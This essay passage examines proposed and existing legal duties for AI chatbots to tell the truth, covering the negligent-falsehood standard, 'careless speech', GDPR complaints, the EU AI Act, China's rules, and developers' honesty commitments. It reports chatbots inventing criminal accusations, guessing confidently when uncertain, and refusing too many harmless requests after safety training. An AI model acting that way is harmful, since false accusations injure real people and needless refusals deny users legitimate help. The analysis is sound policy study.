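*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed early proposal for setting duties of truthfulness in advance. It distinguishes honest systems, which state only what they believe, from truthful ones, which avoid stating falsehoods. Laws against human lying, such as those on perjury and fraud, depend on what the speaker believed. Since nobody can easily inspect an AI system's beliefs, if it has any, the paper proposes judging the truth of its statements instead.

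Banning every false statement would be too strict, because some errors are unavoidable. For example, a system might repeat a finding that every textbook accepted until it was overturned last week. Evans and colleagues therefore propose banning "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that were unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise as such. This standard rises as the technology improves. Inventing a court case was harder to avoid in 2022, when most chatbots could not look anything up, than it is for a system that can search a database of real cases.

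The scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed four years later suggests how to put a number on "unacceptably likely". Under a 99% threshold, for example, a false accusation would be negligent if the model had given it a 90% chance of being true. If the model had wrongly put the chance above 99%, an evaluator would have to ask whether a better-calibrated model was feasible.

Evans and colleagues want institutions to evaluate systems both before and after release. A certifier would first test the model, and an adjudicator would later rule on statements that people complained about. Both are necessary because a model can pass every test and still give a false answer to a question that no tester thought of.

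A ban on false statements still allows true but misleading ones. The chatbot could correctly tell the homeowner that two customers had reported the builder to the police, and leave out that the police had found nothing. One answer in the proposal is that the user can ask a follow-up question, such as whether the last reply was misleading, and a false "no" would itself breach the standard. This helps people who are already suspicious, but the homeowner has no reason to ask.

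### Careless speech

Many of the worst effects of chatbots may come from answers that no adjudicator would call false. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) call these answers "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident output that contains subtle inaccuracies, misleading references, oversimplifications or bias. For example, an answer that gives only one cause of the First World War is not a lie, but if millions of students get that same answer, a disputed question starts to look settled.

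They build on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, which is speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. In their view, language models are "incidental truth tellers", because a claim that appears often in the training text is more likely to appear in an answer, whether or not evidence supports it. They don't expect more data to fix this, since developers don't check all the data for truth and also train their models to be helpful and persuasive.

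Wachter and colleagues then searched European law for existing duties to tell the truth. They found duties in particular fields, such as journalism, science, education and advertising, but no general one. Libraries and archives seemed a promising comparison because people use chatbots as reference works. They found the German autocomplete decision of 2013 the most promising precedent. It required Google to act on complaints, and they suggest that the equivalent for a language model would be further training to correct known hallucinations. But careless speech usually harms no particular person, and they accept that the claimant in that case won because Google's suggestions damaged his reputation.

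They therefore propose a new legal duty for developers to minimise careless speech. A developer would have to align its models with reliable sources, draw on a variety of them, report publicly on how it did so, and involve the public when a topic is contentious. A summary by the University of Oxford (2024), where the three work, gives more practical examples, such as disclosing training data and models' limitations, explaining how models are fine-tuned, and building fact-checking and confidence scores into answers.

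An inspector could check fairly easily whether a company had published its methods or added confidence scores, but would find it much harder to judge whether its answers about the First World War represented enough historians. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that these harms are hard to measure. Their proposal therefore works better as a set of duties about how companies build and explain their systems than as a test of any particular answer. The negligent-falsehood standard is better suited to testing individual answers because an adjudicator can apply it to one sentence, but it would miss cases where many defensible sentences mislead together.

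### Who decides what is true?

The main objection to both proposals is that somebody has to decide what is true, and may do it badly or dishonestly. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the institutions that judge AI systems and use them for censorship and propaganda, and that early standards might set lasting precedents.

Wachter and colleagues reply that no single body, public or private, should be the arbiter of truth. Their account of truth is procedural, based on how people investigate, debate and justify claims, and they do not want models to match one official body of knowledge. They add that doing nothing does not avoid the problem, because developers already decide privately what their models treat as true.

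That is a reasonable answer for history or economics, but it makes the duty vaguer. Many of the false outputs in court so far don't require such a procedure because they concern matters of record, such as whether a builder has a conviction or a university has a campus. On disputed questions, a system can list who holds which view without taking a side. A law limited to checkable facts would not cover a lot of careless speech, but it would give a government much less opportunity for abuse.

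Existing policies already show this danger. China's rules on generative AI call for accuracy and, in the same article, require services to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts outputs. A later administration could keep the word "truthful" but name an opposing ideology as the source of distortion.

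Free expression is a related problem. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, and most of the justices rejected the idea that false statements lack constitutional protection simply because they are false. If a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, which the judge in *Garcia* left undecided, an American law against all false outputs would probably fail. Defenders of such a law can point out that people would still be free to say whatever they liked themselves. A narrower law would still be safer, such as one requiring a company to publish its test results or to meet the accuracy it advertises.

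European courts give legislators more room to restrict businesses. Wachter and colleagues cite a ruling that allowed a ban on marketing wine as "easily digestible", because protecting public health justified limiting the producer's freedom. They argue that protecting shared knowledge could justify limiting AI developers too, but concede that courts have not yet recognised truthfulness as such a public interest. A misleading health claim is also a more concrete danger than a simplified history lesson.

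Developers also object to the cost, and to the risk that their models will refuse too much. The negligent-falsehood standard partly addresses the cost, because it requires only what is feasible at the time. It does little to prevent excessive refusals, since a model that never asserts anything never breaches it. The Apertus project found that safety training can make a model refuse far more requests, including harmless ones. A duty therefore has to protect useful answers as well as prevent false ones. It also has to exempt fiction, where events are meant to be invented.

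A certificate may also make people trust a system too much. Suppose an ordinary chatbot gets four answers in 100 wrong and its users catch half of the mistakes. If a certified chatbot gets only two wrong but its users stop checking, they miss two mistakes, just as the ordinary chatbot's users do. Publishing the error rate beside the certificate would help, though the experiments on disclaimers suggest it would not help everyone.

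### False personal data under the GDPR

Europe already has one general accuracy duty that applies to chatbots. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate. A company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking account of why it uses the data. A person can demand a correction, and the company normally has a month to respond. Fines can reach 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

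The duty does not depend on harm or on anyone's state of mind, so in theory it is what the builder needs. But it covers only information about living people, so neither a company such as Wolf River Electric nor a patient who received wrong information about a drug can use it.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested the duty against OpenAI twice. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date inside the model. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would also block everything else about him. The Austrian regulator received the complaint and decided in September 2024 that the case was not solely an Austrian matter. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, shows that the complaint reached the complaint-handling unit of Ireland's Data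 Protection Commission in January 2025 and was still pending that December.

In the second, far more serious case, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It described him as a man who had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. In its complaint of 20 March 2025 to Norway's regulator, noyb (2025) argued that OpenAI had breached the accuracy principle. It asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model to eliminate inaccurate results.

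OpenAI warns that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb's lawyer said "a tiny disclaimer" is clearly not enough, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A taskforce of European regulators had taken a similar view in May 2024, saying that warnings help users interpret ChatGPT's output but do not satisfy the accuracy principle by themselves.

Regulators first have to accept that an invented murder accusation is personal data. Jansen and Meyerdierks (2026) argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. Holmen has a strong case on that test, because he asked a factual question and got an answer that mixed the invention with real details. The result would differ if he had asked for a horror story about himself.

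It is also unclear what OpenAI would have to correct. Sadeddine and colleagues note that experts still debate whether a model contains a copy of the personal data it learned from. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that it does not, and that people can therefore demand corrections to a system's outputs but not to the model itself. If that is right, filtering the outputs might be enough. noyb wants more than a filter. When it filed the complaint, it said that ChatGPT, which could by then search the web, had stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but that the false information might remain in the model.

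Neither complaint has produced a ruling. The Holmen case moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base, and noyb still listed it as pending 20 months after filing. Regulators in several other European countries opened investigations into ChatGPT in spring 2023. Poland's investigation followed a complaint by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about invented details of his life, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

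Italy's regulator went furthest, fining OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several GDPR violations, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, as Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* reports. According to PPC Land, the court held that Italy lost jurisdiction when Ireland became OpenAI's lead regulator in February 2024, because Italy had not yet reached a final decision. Ireland's regulator therefore now largely determines how strong the accuracy duty is.

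The Irish regulator closed one such complaint after an amicable resolution between an AI company and a person who had asked for their data and objected to its use (DPC, 2026). The company said that it had found no trace of the person's email address in its training data, and promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training. That may satisfy someone who wants privacy, but it would not have helped Holmen much, because a model can falsely call a man a murderer even if no document in its training data does. With less true information about him, a model might even guess more.

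### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act contains an accuracy rule, but most chatbots fall outside it. The rule covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help judges. These must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the company must state in the instructions for use what that level is and how it measured it. The rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

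The rule is a useful model because it requires a company to commit to a number, though it doesn't set that number. It would not have covered the chatbots in the Walters or Holmen cases, which were general-purpose products.

For those, the Act mainly requires transparency. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. A business that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that the text is AI-generated, unless a person reviewed it and someone took editorial responsibility for it. Wachter and colleagues object that labelling an answer as machine-written gives no information about whether it is true. The exception for reviewed text, however, gives publishers a reason to have someone check it.

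Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, but these do not include a duty to produce true answers. Developers must document how they trained and tested a model, give information to the businesses that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If a developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risks, and the developer must also evaluate it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

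A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter focuses on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. It lists a tendency to hallucinate among the traits that developers should consider as possible sources of these risks, but a developer can comply with the code even if its model falsely claims that a builder has a criminal conviction.

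Wachter and colleagues expected little more from the rules on compensation. They concluded that the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, would not cover careless speech.

### China's retreat from guaranteed accuracy

China considered a much stricter rule and abandoned it. A draft from April 2023 said that generated content should be true and accurate, and that providers should prevent false information. If a user reported prohibited content, the provider would have had three months to retrain the model so that it would not produce the content again.

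The Interim Measures that took effect on 15 August 2023 are more modest. A provider must take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make its output more accurate and reliable. It must also take effective measures to make its training data more truthful and accurate. They drop the three-month limit, but a provider that finds illegal content must still act promptly, including by retraining the model. Providers must run a complaints system and publish how long they take to respond.

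The change replaced a duty to produce accurate outputs with a duty to try to do so. The Hangzhou court applied the final version in the case of the non-existent campus. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, expects courts to demand more from providers that have more control over their systems and profit more from them. Liang advises companies to keep records of incidents and of each version of their warnings.

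A duty to try to be accurate is easier to obey, but it leaves a court to guess how much accuracy is enough. The draft's deadline for retraining was unrealistic for some errors, but a shorter deadline for blocking a specific false statement would have been realistic.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Developers have meanwhile written their own standards. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. In earlier versions, OpenAI told models not to mislead users and to express uncertainty when appropriate. It also ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

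That ranking is close to the scoring rule that OpenAI's researchers later recommended. But in Artificial Analysis's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra still guessed more than half the time when it lacked the right answer.

OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. One is honesty and transparency, but the foundation is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI says it relies more on values because capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This may well produce better behaviour, but it also makes the document harder to enforce, because testing whether a model is honest is harder than testing whether it gives no answer rather than a wrong one.

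Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, goes further on lying. Under it, Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone", including through white lies that many people consider polite. Claude should also not convey more confidence than it has. These rules apply to sincere assertions, so Claude may still write fiction or argue a case on request. In practice, Claude Opus 5.5 did only somewhat better than OpenAI's model in the same tests.

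Both documents cover honesty more than accuracy. A model that sincerely reports a false belief keeps the promise not to lie, but the builder still loses the job. The passages on uncertainty would help him more.

A user would struggle to enforce either document as a contract, because each describes how a company hopes to shape its models and guarantees no particular result. A regulator has a better chance under consumer-protection law, where it can treat a misleading public statement as deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission has long done this when companies broke their published privacy policies. Gillis and colleagues note that state attorneys general can typically seek injunctions and civil penalties under similar state laws.

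The regulator would still need a statement specific enough to disprove. "We want our model to be honest" is true as long as the company wants that, whereas training records could disprove a claim about the company's conduct, such as "We train our model to decline when it is unsure." The regulator would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, few of whom read these documents. It could more easily pursue a company that quotes its honesty principles in an advertisement.

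Legislators could remove some of this difficulty by making published commitments binding. In 2025, California required the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, follow them, and avoid materially misleading statements about them. A similar law on truthfulness might work, but it would also give companies a reason to promise less, so it would need a minimum standard that they could not remove by rewriting their commitments.

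These documents fit awkwardly with the idea that a chatbot is just a tool, because nobody writes rules about honesty for a tool such as a compass. But having standards of conduct doesn't make a system a person. A school that trains guide dogs can set standards for its dogs' behavior, test them before placing them with blind people, and withdraw a dog that fails. The dog owes nobody a legal duty, and the school cannot excuse poor training by saying the dog made its own decision. A developer can write "Claude should" or "the assistant should" in the same sense and remain responsible for the training.

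### Writing a duty that an inspector can check

Most existing duties are either broad and hard to measure, like the GDPR's accuracy principle, or measurable but limited to systems that few people use. A better duty would first specify a domain, since no single error rate makes sense for both film trivia and drug doses. It should be a domain where falsehoods do serious harm and reliable records exist, such as criminal convictions, medicines or voting rules. Choosing such domains would also keep the regulator out of most political arguments.

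The duty then needs a maximum error rate, and the drafter has to say what it is a percentage of. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot about 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a conviction for fraud. The chatbot correctly reports 90 of those convictions, misses ten, and falsely accuses 50 other people. Its error rate across all 10,000 answers is 0.6%, but 50 of its 140 accusations, more than a third, are false. To protect the builder, the law should limit the share of accusations that are false.

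The test must also be large enough to support the claimed error rate. If an auditor asks 3,000 randomly chosen questions and finds no false accusations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. In general, a test of *n* questions with no errors supports a claimed rate of about 3/*n*. Pieces Technologies advertised fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000, and a tester would need about 300,000 summaries without one to support that figure. Very low error limits therefore require very large tests, so legislators who set them should let auditors automate some of the checking.

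If the duty set only a maximum error rate, a chatbot could meet it by refusing every question. The duty should therefore require a model to abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold suited to the domain, and to answer a minimum share of answerable questions correctly. In the example, the chatbot found 90 of the 100 real convictions. A new version that made no false accusations but found only five would leave a homeowner who is about to hire a real fraudster worse off.

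Even a system that meets both targets will sometimes produce a false accusation, and the person accused needs a quick way to have it corrected. A complaint should identify the output and explain how to check the claim. The developer might then have three days to block the claim if it cannot find a source, and 30 days to make a lasting correction or give reasons for refusing. Letting the developer keep claims it can source would protect true statements from people who want to hide them. Similarly, under the GDPR, a person who disputes the accuracy of data can already ask a company to restrict its use while the company checks it.

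Because models reword their answers, the developer should also have to test the correction. It could ask the model about the builder several hundred times, in different words and languages, and keep the results. It should repeat the test whenever it replaces the model, since the falsehood may return in the new version.

Developers know their own systems best, but they have the most to gain from an easy test. A company that pays its auditor can shop around for a lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A regulator could avoid this by assigning accredited auditors and charging developers for the work. The auditors should keep most of their questions secret so that developers can't train on them. They should also publish results by language, because a model may make more false statements in Serbian than in English. The certifiers that Evans and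 colleagues proposed could do this work, and a separate adjudicator could handle disputed complaints.

If a developer missed the target, the regulator could fine it or make it withdraw the feature. The regulator would not have to prove that a particular accusation caused a particular person to lose a job, so a careless developer could still be penalized even if no single victim could show that a precaution would have helped.
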